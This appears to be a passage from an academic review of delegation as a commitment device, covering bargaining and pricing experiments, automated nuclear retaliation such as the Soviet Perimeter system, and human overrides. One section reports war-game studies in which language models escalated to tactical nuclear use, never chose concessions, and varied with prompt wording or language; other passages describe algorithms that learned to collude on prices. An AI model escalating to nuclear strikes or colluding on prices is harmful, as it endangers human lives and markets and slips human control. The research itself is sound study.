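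In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) conclude that whether delegating helps the proposer depends on how much power responders have to refuse and on how the contract pays the agent. In their experiment, proposers hired agents who competed for the work. Proposers who had to use an agent offered significantly more than those who made their own offers. An agent who earns nothing after a refusal, for instance, might prefer to make an offer that is unlikely to be refused.

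### Owners who avoided the aggressive contract

Huck and colleagues tested the theory of managers' contracts on 72 students in Berlin. The market matched the earlier quantity example, apart from some rounding. Each firm had an owner and a manager. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus for sales. All four participants saw which contracts the owners had chosen, and each manager then chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. In theory, both owners should choose the bonus, even though each would earn about 288 if both did and 400 if neither did.

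Owners rarely did so. The table shows how often they chose the bonus and how much the managers produced when only one manager had it.

| | Owners choosing the bonus | Output of manager with bonus | Output of manager without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 28 | 16 |
| Same rival throughout | 18% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New rival each year, four decisions a year | 16% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| New rival each year, one decision a year | 27% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

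When both managers had the same contract, their total output was fairly close to the prediction. When only one had the bonus, the other should in theory have cut his output, but he produced nearly as much as his rival.

This punished the rival at little cost to the manager's own firm. In the first version of the experiment, a manager who expected his rival to produce 24.3 units would have earned his firm the most by producing about 18. Producing 23 instead reduced his own firm's earnings by about 27 and the rival's by about 125. An owner who was the only one to offer the bonus therefore earned 293 on average instead of the predicted 448, and would have done better with a profit-only contract. Owners appear to have learned this, since none of them chose the bonus in the last five years of the second version.

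Owners may also have avoided the bonus to cooperate with each other. Huck and colleagues think this explains only part of the result. In an earlier experiment with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% with a fixed one, and cooperation declined over time. The owners chose the cooperative contract far more often than that, and in two of the three versions they chose it more often as the experiment went on.

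The managers' behavior suggests that they disliked earning less than a rival. Professional managers may care less about this, and Bloomfield's evidence suggests that large companies added revenue-based pay once their competitors could see it. Huck and colleagues also suspect that the theory would predict behavior better if the firms had different costs, since participants would then expect some inequality.

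In theory, owners should give their managers softer incentives when firms' choices are strategic complements. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) found that owners in an experiment did not do this. The managers already cooperated more than the theory predicts, so the owners may have seen no need to encourage cooperation.

### Programs that play for a group

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all had a 90% chance of losing it. A group would reach 120 if everyone gave 2 each round, but each player would rather let the others pay.

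In one version of the experiment, participants played for themselves. In a second, they picked one of five ready-made programs, and in a third, they set up their own program, which responded to what the rest of the group had given. Participants could not change their program once the game began. In a fourth version, three people played alongside three programs taken from earlier successful groups.

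| Who made the decisions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Ready-made programs | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that participants set up | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

People who chose a ready-made program tended to avoid the one that never contributed. However, the evidence that delegation helped is weak. Even if delegation had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between the 12 groups of people and the 23 groups of programs would arise by chance about one time in five. The groups of people also came from a separate, earlier experiment. The pandemic cut short the sessions in the last two rows, according to *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the study.

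A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), produced a more complicated result. It studied 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of loss if the group missed it. Giving half of one's money and reaching the target now had the same average payoff as giving nothing and taking the risk. Some groups could choose among three contributions per round (0, 2 or 4), and others among five (0 to 4).

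With three options, groups that used programs contributed more than groups that played for themselves, but were no more likely to reach the target. With five options, they contributed about the same, but only about half reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups that played for themselves. The programs tended to give too much or too little, and nobody could correct them halfway through. Even when contributions averaged close to 80, many groups fell short.

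After the first game, participants played an unannounced second one. Those who had used programs could see how the others had set theirs up and could change their own. If their group had failed, they typically raised their contributions. Groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to do worse in the second game than those that had succeeded, but this comparison rests on only seven failed groups.

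Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who set up programs may have seen a low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal. These participants may also have decided more calmly because they were not reacting to each round as it happened.

### Markets where one firm uses a program

In Normann and Sternberg's *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2021), three firms repeatedly chose between a high price and a low one. Each firm earned 800 per round if all three chose the high price and 480 if all chose the low price. If only one firm chose the low price, it earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing.

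In some markets, a program made one firm's decisions and a participant collected the firm's earnings. The program charged the high price in the first round. After that, it was more likely to charge the high price if more of its two rivals had done so in the previous round. If only one had, the probability was one half.

Prices were significantly higher in these markets than in those with three human decision-makers. All three firms earned more as a result, but the firm with the program earned significantly less than its rivals. This was partly because the program's forgiving rule sometimes led it to charge the high price while a rival was still undercutting it, and it then earned nothing. A firm might therefore gain by using such a program but gain more if a competitor used it instead, much as Australian petrol retailers may each have wanted a rival to give up its price data.

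The effect depends on the program. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, ran similar markets with programs that had learned to set prices through Q-learning and then kept their strategies fixed. When one of three firms used such a program, the market was more competitive than an all-human one. When most firms used programs, prices could exceed those in all-human markets, especially if the human sellers were inexperienced.

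### Why people behave differently through a delegate

A player who is bound in advance cannot retaliate in anger or give in to temptation halfway through a game. Writing instructions also makes the player think about the whole game at once. Both effects could help a group cooperate. But delegating also distances people from the consequences of their choices and may shift some of the blame to the delegate, which could make it easier to be selfish.

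De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people who acted through machines cooperated more and treated others more fairly. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, the same researchers found an equal increase in fairness when participants stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, so the increase did not require a machine. But stating every decision in advance both binds people to their choices and makes them plan, and the comparison does not show which of these made them fairer.

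A research program by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis may help to separate the two. According to the research center RC Trust (2026), it will involve 3,200 participants in four games. Participants will play for themselves, have to delegate to an AI, or choose whether to delegate. They will keep control over what the AI aims to do, for example by writing its rules or its prompt.

In the first results, delegating made people more generous in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say. Planning might explain this, but being bound can hardly do so, because the other person cannot do anything to provoke retaliation. In the other three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, delegating reduced cooperation. Participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, so their choice to delegate may be weak evidence of how cooperative they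 are.

Some experiments isolate the role of blame more directly. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in the decision and the transfer. About 35% involved ChatGPT, even though it took much longer, and they gave significantly less than those who did not.

This was probably not just because selfish people chose the AI, since generous people were more likely to involve it. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. A control version kept the distance between giver and recipient the same but replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used the AI to shift responsibility. Their title calls this "strategic delegation", but the recipient made no decision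 that the delegate could influence.

Human delegates can serve the same purpose. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to choose delegates who would give away the least. In another experiment, by Bartling and Fischbacher, more people delegated when others could punish them, because the delegate then took the punishment. Terrucha and colleagues cite evidence that a machine protects its principal from punishment even better than a human delegate does.

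The other side may also behave differently when it knows about the delegate. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five standard two-person games. ChatGPT could decide for one person in each pair, either because that person chose to delegate or because the experimenters assigned it at random. The other person sometimes knew whether ChatGPT was deciding.

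When people knew they faced ChatGPT, they offered, trusted and cooperated less, even though a real person would receive whatever ChatGPT earned. This lowered expected payoffs by 6% on average and by 10% in the ultimatum game. When people did not know who was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward a human. Participants seem to have anticipated the reaction to ChatGPT, since they delegated 42% of their decisions when delegation was hidden and 38% when it was visible.

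Participants expected less kindness from the AI. They did not appear to be punishing others for delegating, since they were about as considerate toward someone who had chosen to use ChatGPT as toward someone whose decision it had taken over at random. Visibility hurt the principal here, whereas in the theory delegation works because it is visible. But these participants could see only that there was a delegate, not what it would do.

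### How far these experiments test commitment

An experiment can test strategic commitment only if the other side can learn the delegate's instructions and respond to them, and the principal cannot change them. The table compares five of the experiments on these points.

| Experiment | What the other side knew about the instructions | How long they stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues | The exact contract | One "year" |
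| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Nothing before the game | The whole game |
| Terrucha and colleagues | Nothing before the first game, and only the old settings before the second | One game |
| Normann and Sternberg | Nothing at first, but the program's prices gave clues | The whole experiment |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Nothing, though some knew that ChatGPT was deciding | One decision |

In the collective-risk games, participants all chose their programs at the same time, so nobody could adjust theirs to someone else's. Any benefit came from being bound or from planning, not from influencing the others' choices. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the first game could serve as a pledge for the second, but participants could change their programs in between, so the pledge did not bind them.

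Normann and Sternberg's program had a better chance of influencing its rivals, because they could learn from its prices over 20 or more rounds. Whether the rivals knew that a program was present made no significant difference. However, the experiment did not include a person who followed the same rule but was free to abandon it. Such a person might have raised prices just as much, which would mean that the effect came from the forgiving rule rather than the commitment.

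None of the five experiments let a principal step in after the delegate had started, so they cannot show how much an override would weaken a commitment.

Huck and colleagues came closest to a full test. The contracts in their experiment were visible and fixed, but rival managers were reluctant to back off even when doing so would have earned their own firms more.

In Huck and colleagues' market, a program that simply maximizes profit would have responded to an aggressive manager by producing about 18 units instead of 23, and the sales bonus would have been profitable. An aggressive delegate may therefore be worth more against a rival's software than against a rival's manager.

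## Automated retaliation by states

A state with nuclear weapons deters attacks by threatening to retaliate. But once an attack has happened, retaliation cannot undo it and may provoke another. Like player 2 after a stingy offer, the state's leaders would only make things worse for themselves by carrying out the threat, so an attacker may not believe it. A threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally is even harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris."

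A machine that launched the missiles by itself could remove the doubt about whether a state would retaliate, since it would launch even if retaliation no longer served a purpose. But a launch system that misreads a radar signal could kill millions of people, a far greater harm than the deal lost when a negotiating program misreads an offer.

### Surviving an attack and tying one's own hands

States have two reasons to automate retaliation, which people often confuse. An attack may kill leaders who would want to retaliate, or cut their communications. Leaders who are still able to retaliate may also be unwilling to do so.

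Automated retaliation ties leaders' hands only if it takes the launch decision away from them while they are alive and might refuse to launch. A state whose enemies doubt its resolve needs this arrangement. A state that fears losing its leaders just needs a way to send the launch order without them, and it can leave them in full control for as long as they are alive and in contact.

Either system can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it. To deter a strike on the leadership, the state only has to convince the enemy that retaliation would follow even if the leaders died. If the enemy instead doubts the leaders' resolve, the state must show that they could not stop the launch.

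### What the Soviet Union built

Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, is the closest thing to an automated retaliation system that any state is known to have built. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how it fitted into the Soviet launch procedure:

1. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the top political and military leaders would confer by telephone. They could then send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself an order to launch.
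3. The General Staff would wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it.
4. If explosions had occurred and a reserve command post had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff, the post could issue the order. Perimeter's command missiles would transmit it directly to the silos.

Accounts differ on whether the last step before launch was automatic. Thompson wrote in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* that the system was meant to guarantee an automatic response. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took the same 2009 report to mean that one man in a hidden bunker would have the launch button. Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

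He did find Soviet documents about a fully automatic mode. In the 1980s, officials discussed switching it on during a crisis and telling the adversary. This would have been a commitment device of the kind Schelling described. But the idea had too little support among the leaders, and the system never operated in this mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before launching.

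The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985 and kept it secret. Valery Yarynich, the officer who had perfected it, later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" because the system could deter only an adversary who knew about it. The journalist David Hoffman recalled this in an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012). The American public learned details only in the early 1990s, after Yarynich spoke to the researcher Bruce Blair.

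Some Americans may have known about Perimeter earlier. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) claims that the United States learned of it and signaled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. But James Woolsey, a former CIA director, seems to have been surprised when Thompson told him about the system. He replied that he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

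In a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources suggest that Perimeter had a different purpose, which was to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to act on an ambiguous alarm. This would work even if the enemy had never heard of the system, which could help explain its secrecy. But this account rests on the recollections of two people, and giving leaders more time to choose is almost the opposite of tying their hands.

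### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation and found none. He told the higher command center that the alarm was false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it.

Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure suggests that Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, was not the only safeguard. Even if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the leaders would have had to send the preliminary command, and the General Staff would then have waited for explosions, which would not have occurred. But relations with the United States were extremely tense that autumn, and nobody can be sure that everyone would have followed the procedure.

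The incident is still a good argument for human judgment. Petrov doubted a signal that the computer had classified as an attack, whereas a program set to launch on that signal would have launched. But one correct decision does not show how often officers would get it right. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. An officer in Petrov's position today might believe the computer.

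### Whether automated threats are more convincing

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles against Russian forces. The warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

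Participants then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In some cases, Putin kept control of the decision. In others, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the threat, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

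Two of the experiments used members of the public, who each saw one of the nuclear threats. The third used Members of Parliament, who saw both. The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the one that Putin controlled.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for ignoring the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
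| 800 members of the public (2023) | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs (2024) | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the non-automated one. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the same experiment, 35% of people given the vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56% of those given an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

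Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the first experiment that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this statement from the later experiments because a real system might include an override. Without it, automation had no significant effect on people's willingness to defy the threat in the second public sample. The theory predicts a weaker effect if people suspect an override, but the experiments did not test this directly.

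The MPs' answers are harder to reconcile with the theory. They put the chance of Russia carrying out either threat at just under 40%, yet they were more willing to give in to the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain about a machine they could not reason with, or expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down.

Members of the public were randomly assigned one of the two nuclear threats, so the differences between their answers are good evidence that the description of automation mattered. They are weaker evidence about real crises, in which leaders consult allies, receive conflicting intelligence and can negotiate. The scenario also left out the problem of verification, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Horowitz had argued in 2019 that doubt about this could make such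 a threat less effective. The experiments did not test whether a leader would be willing to give up control.

In the scenario, Russia used its threat to protect a conquest. If automation makes threats more convincing, it could help aggressors as well as states that want to deter them.

### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin start from the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about 15. Against new hypersonic missiles, the president might have at most six minutes to decide.

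They consider three ways to deal with this. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, attack first when it saw an enemy preparing to, or put its own missiles close enough to rivals to push them toward arms control. Because each has serious drawbacks, they suggest a fourth, in which the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

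Lowther and McGiffin argue mainly about the ability to respond, since the president in their scenario lacks time rather than resolve. But their proposed system would also take away the president's choice during an attack. They acknowledge that it would go well beyond Perimeter because the machine would assess the incoming threat itself. They also concede that AI often fails and that a learning system would have no past nuclear wars to learn from.

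O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Johnson, in *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines*, argues that replacing human empathy, intuition and critical thinking with AI would be destabilizing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even researchers who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear systems generally want people to decide whether to launch. These researchers hope AI will make early warning more accurate, which would give leaders more time to decide.

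Soviet planners responded differently to short warning times. They had no radars near American territory that could detect missiles early, so they planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, rather than rely on warning. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders whose forces can retaliate after absorbing an attack do not have to decide within six minutes.

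Lowther and McGiffin object that this approach means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But an automated launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. It would save those lives only if it deterred the attack, and forces able to survive a first strike might deter it just as well.

### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may still influence the advice their leaders receive. Simulated crises also show whether current models have the qualities needed in a retaliation system, which would have to launch after a real attack and at no other time.

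*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that five older models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action that could differ from what they had announced.

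Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne also found that credibility did not guarantee peace. When Claude played against itself, both sides had a reputation for doing what they said, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which trusted each other's word about as much, played for 40 turns. These were single games in which either side could change course every turn, so they provide little evidence about threats that nobody can withdraw.

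A model's behavior can also depend heavily on its instructions. In a war game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players avoided war until one side received the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so it is unclear why they were more restrained than Payne's players. In Payne's games, a deadline had a similar effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

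An AI model can make different decisions when given identical instructions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in many variations and asked each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model launches a strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Several other models launched almost every time, regardless of language. The prompt presented the crisis as an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so these rates do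 not predict how a model would act in a real crisis.

If a government delegated retaliation to such a model, neither it nor its enemy would know what it had threatened. An unpredictable delegate may frighten an enemy, but it gives the enemy less reason to behave well, since the delegate might attack anyway. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such games should not inform policy or crisis decisions without an auditable case that they are safe to use. For now, he would use them to expose the failures of AI systems that might influence decisions.

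### From a false signal to a war

Some threats work by creating a risk of an accident. Schelling described two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." A leader who switches on an unreliable launch system makes a similar threat, and the more likely an accident seems, the more reason the enemy has to give in.

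How easily an accident could happen depends mainly on what triggers a launch.

| System | What triggers a launch | Who decides at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter as it operated | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership, after a preliminary command | Officers, with an unknown degree of freedom |
| The automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed | The same conditions | Possibly nobody |
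| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | Detection of an incoming attack | An AI system, following the president's earlier choices |
| The Russian system in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario | Detection of NATO missiles or strike aircraft | An AI system |

A satellite error like the one in 1983 could not have met Perimeter's conditions, because there would have been no explosions, but it could trigger a system that launches as soon as it detects an attack. If the other state had a similar system, that system would detect the real missiles and respond as designed, and the two states could be at war without either government having chosen it.

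Two systems could also provoke each other before either side launched an attack. One might put its forces on alert in response to a false signal. The other might interpret this as preparation for an attack and do the same, which would seem to confirm the false signal. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could accelerate such spirals and overwhelm leaders with information. Automated traders caused a comparable chain reaction in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost about $1 trillion in minutes, although the market recovered and a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

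*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study that used a war game, argues that deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people, but that with autonomous systems a government may also have to predict how a rival's machines will interpret its own machines. The study recommends evaluating whether new systems are likely to cause escalation before relying on them. It also suggests examining cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly attacked friendly forces or civilians.

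An enemy might create the false signal deliberately, or disable the system before attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which people with relevant military, government or academic experience could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so in a tense crisis. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that could hack the system also launched a nuclear attack. The games did not involve automated retaliation, but they suggest that relying on software to retaliate could tempt an enemy to attack the software first.

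A calculation shows how automation could deter attacks and still make war more likely. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.5% a year if people control retaliation and 0.3% if a machine does. Suppose also that the warning system has a 5% chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm, and that people would recognize 99% of such alarms as false, while the machine would recognize 90%.

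| Who decides | Deliberate attack | Launch after a false alarm | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| A machine | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The machine prevents two-fifths of deliberate attacks but raises the total risk of war over 30 years from about 15% to 21%. It would have to recognize 95% of false alarms to keep the total risk from rising. Better deterrence has a limited benefit because it can remove at most the original 0.5% risk of attack.

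If the enemy installed the same kind of machine, its false alarms could add another 0.5 percentage points a year, and the first state could not prevent them by improving its own sensors. Even this figure assumes that the two machines' false alarms are independent. If each machine counted the other's alert as evidence of an attack, a single false alarm could set off both.

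## Human override and the pressure to remove it

A human override protects the principal from her delegate's mistakes, but it can also give a rival reason to doubt the delegate's threats and promises. For example, a leader who can cancel a launch after a false alarm can also decide not to retaliate after a real attack. Overrides in bargaining and pricing software can create the same problem.

### When the rival expects the principal to step in

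The division of 10 shows how an override weakens a threat. Suppose principal 1 visibly sends a delegate who cannot accept less than 7, but she can step in if the talks stall. Principal 2 can concede and take 3, or he can hold out. If he holds out and she steps in, she will accept 3 rather than get nothing, which leaves him with 7.

If he thinks Principal 1 will step in with probability s, holding out is worth 7s to him, so he concedes only if s is below 3/7, or about 43%. She gets 7 if he concedes, but only 3 if he is certain she will step in. She therefore does better when she can't step in, provided he knows it.

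She does worst when her override is likely but not certain. If s is 50%, he holds out, and she gets 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI agents and warns that making threats through them effectively takes people out of the loop, which could be disastrous. But it adds that such commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene", which gives principals more reason to delegate to AI.

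The argument is weaker when the principal's main worry is that the delegate will go too far. In Lohmann's model of central banking, for instance, the government did better with an override that carried a penalty for use than with no override. The argument can also hold when an override is possible. Principal 1 keeps her 7 as long as principal 2 thinks she is unlikely enough to step in, perhaps because she is hard to reach.

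### An unreliable override can be worse than none

Now suppose that both principals choose their agents at the same time, as in the original example. If two inflexible agents reach a deadlock, the principals intervene with probability r and split the 10 evenly. If they don't intervene, the talks end in an impasse.

An inflexible agent used to earn nothing against another inflexible agent, but it now earns 5r on average. If the rival sends an inflexible agent with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

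5 − 2p = 7(1 − p) + 5rp

so p = 0.4/(1 − r). The more likely the principals are to step in, the more often they send inflexible agents.

| Chance that principals step in (r) | How often each sends an inflexible agent | Talks that reach a deadlock | Talks that end in an impasse | Each principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 28% | 21% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 32% | 3.4 |
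| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |

At r = 0.5, the principals rescue half of all deadlocks, but deadlocks are four times as common as before, so twice as many talks fail. The override makes people careless, as insurance can, because a deadlock is less likely to be final.

Once r exceeds 0.6, holding out against an inflexible agent brings more than the 3 from conceding. Both principals then always send inflexible agents, but neither gains an advantage, since the other no longer gives way. Deadlocks cannot become more common, so making the override more reliable now helps. But the principals do not get back to 4.2 until r reaches 0.84.

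If an override is certain to happen, each principal gets the full 5 again, but the principals end up handling every negotiation themselves, so the agents save them no work. If the time and effort of stepping in reduced each principal's payoff by 1, each would get 4, slightly less than with no override.

These figures assume that both principals follow the symmetric equilibrium. When r is below 0.6, there are also equilibria in which one side always gives way. The override makes no difference in those equilibria because deadlocks never happen.

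### People prefer an algorithm they can overrule

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested how an override affects people's willingness to delegate and the resulting prices. They assigned 100 participants to each of three versions of a pricing experiment. Participants played five games in pairs, which the experimenters shuffled between games. In each round, two sellers set prices, and 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper one. After every round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

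In the first version, participants set all prices themselves. In the second, they could hand pricing over to an algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take it back until the game ended. In the third, they could adopt the same algorithm and change its price in any round.

The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 until the other seller charged a different price. It then charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. If both sellers used the algorithm without overriding it, each earned 120 per round, and no other strategy could earn more against it. Participants who could use the algorithm saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment and practiced against it.

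On average, 82% of participants adopted the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53% when they could not. But the algorithm did not keep prices high in either version. The table shows the average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices.

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Algorithm without override | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Algorithm with override | 2.09 | 2.22 |

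By the last game, prices were significantly lower in both versions with an algorithm than in the one without. People who set their own prices had gradually learned to cooperate.

When participants could not override the algorithm, it often competed against a person. In about 35% of these mixed markets, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm's price of 4, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. Doing this perfectly would earn an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, so Normann and colleagues think these participants wanted to beat their opponent. They did so easily, as sellers with the algorithm earned only 21 on average, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. Many participants who had used the algorithm stopped using it in later games.

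Participants who could override the algorithm often did. When it recommended a price of 1, they charged more than that 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game. This prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1. They also often undercut its recommendation of 4. When both sellers had adopted the algorithm but could override it, they earned about 69 each per round, compared with 120 when neither could.

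Two sellers who used the algorithm were therefore much better off without an override, although customers benefited from the lower prices when there was one. Part of the gap may reflect who adopted the algorithm, since an override also attracts people who never intended to follow the algorithm.

The override also made the algorithm harder to recognize. Without the override, participants put the chance that their opponent had used the algorithm at 81% when the opponent had and 38% when the opponent had not. With it, the figures were 59% and 46%. A seller has less to gain from an algorithm's reputation for keeping to a rule when opponents have trouble telling the algorithm from a person.

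People also like to keep control when they have no rival to influence. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose between an algorithm and an equally accurate person for help with predictions. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not adjust its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. However, their adjustments made the final decisions worse. Participants were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations, which overrides are meant to fix.

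### What managers do with an override

Most models of pricing algorithms leave out the manager, but Leisten's 2024 model includes managers who can overrule algorithms that respond to rivals' prices. In such a market, an algorithm commits the firm only to prices that the manager will not overrule.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a related case, in which algorithms keep prices high until one seller goes back to pricing by hand. They assume that this person does about as well over time as the best single price would have done. If the seller was earning no more than the median, the average market price falls to at most

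(1 + ln N)/N

of the highest possible price, where N is the number of sellers. That limit is 85% with two sellers but only 33% with ten. If five sellers price by hand, it is about 9%, however many sellers there are. A seller might therefore want its competitors to give up their overrides as well. But Collina and colleagues also show that algorithms designed to respond to such a change can keep prices high.

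The fashion retailer Zalando has tested the effect of blocking managers' overrides of its pricing algorithm. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there, covering around 700,000 products. Three of the four researchers worked for the company. The algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country, and managers can replace it with a larger one. Managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm may miss, but they set the same discount in every country. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

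The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for which the company's software predicted that overrides would do badly. For 15 days, Zalando secretly blocked the managers' changes to a randomly chosen part of this group. Prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but profits rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profits is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money.

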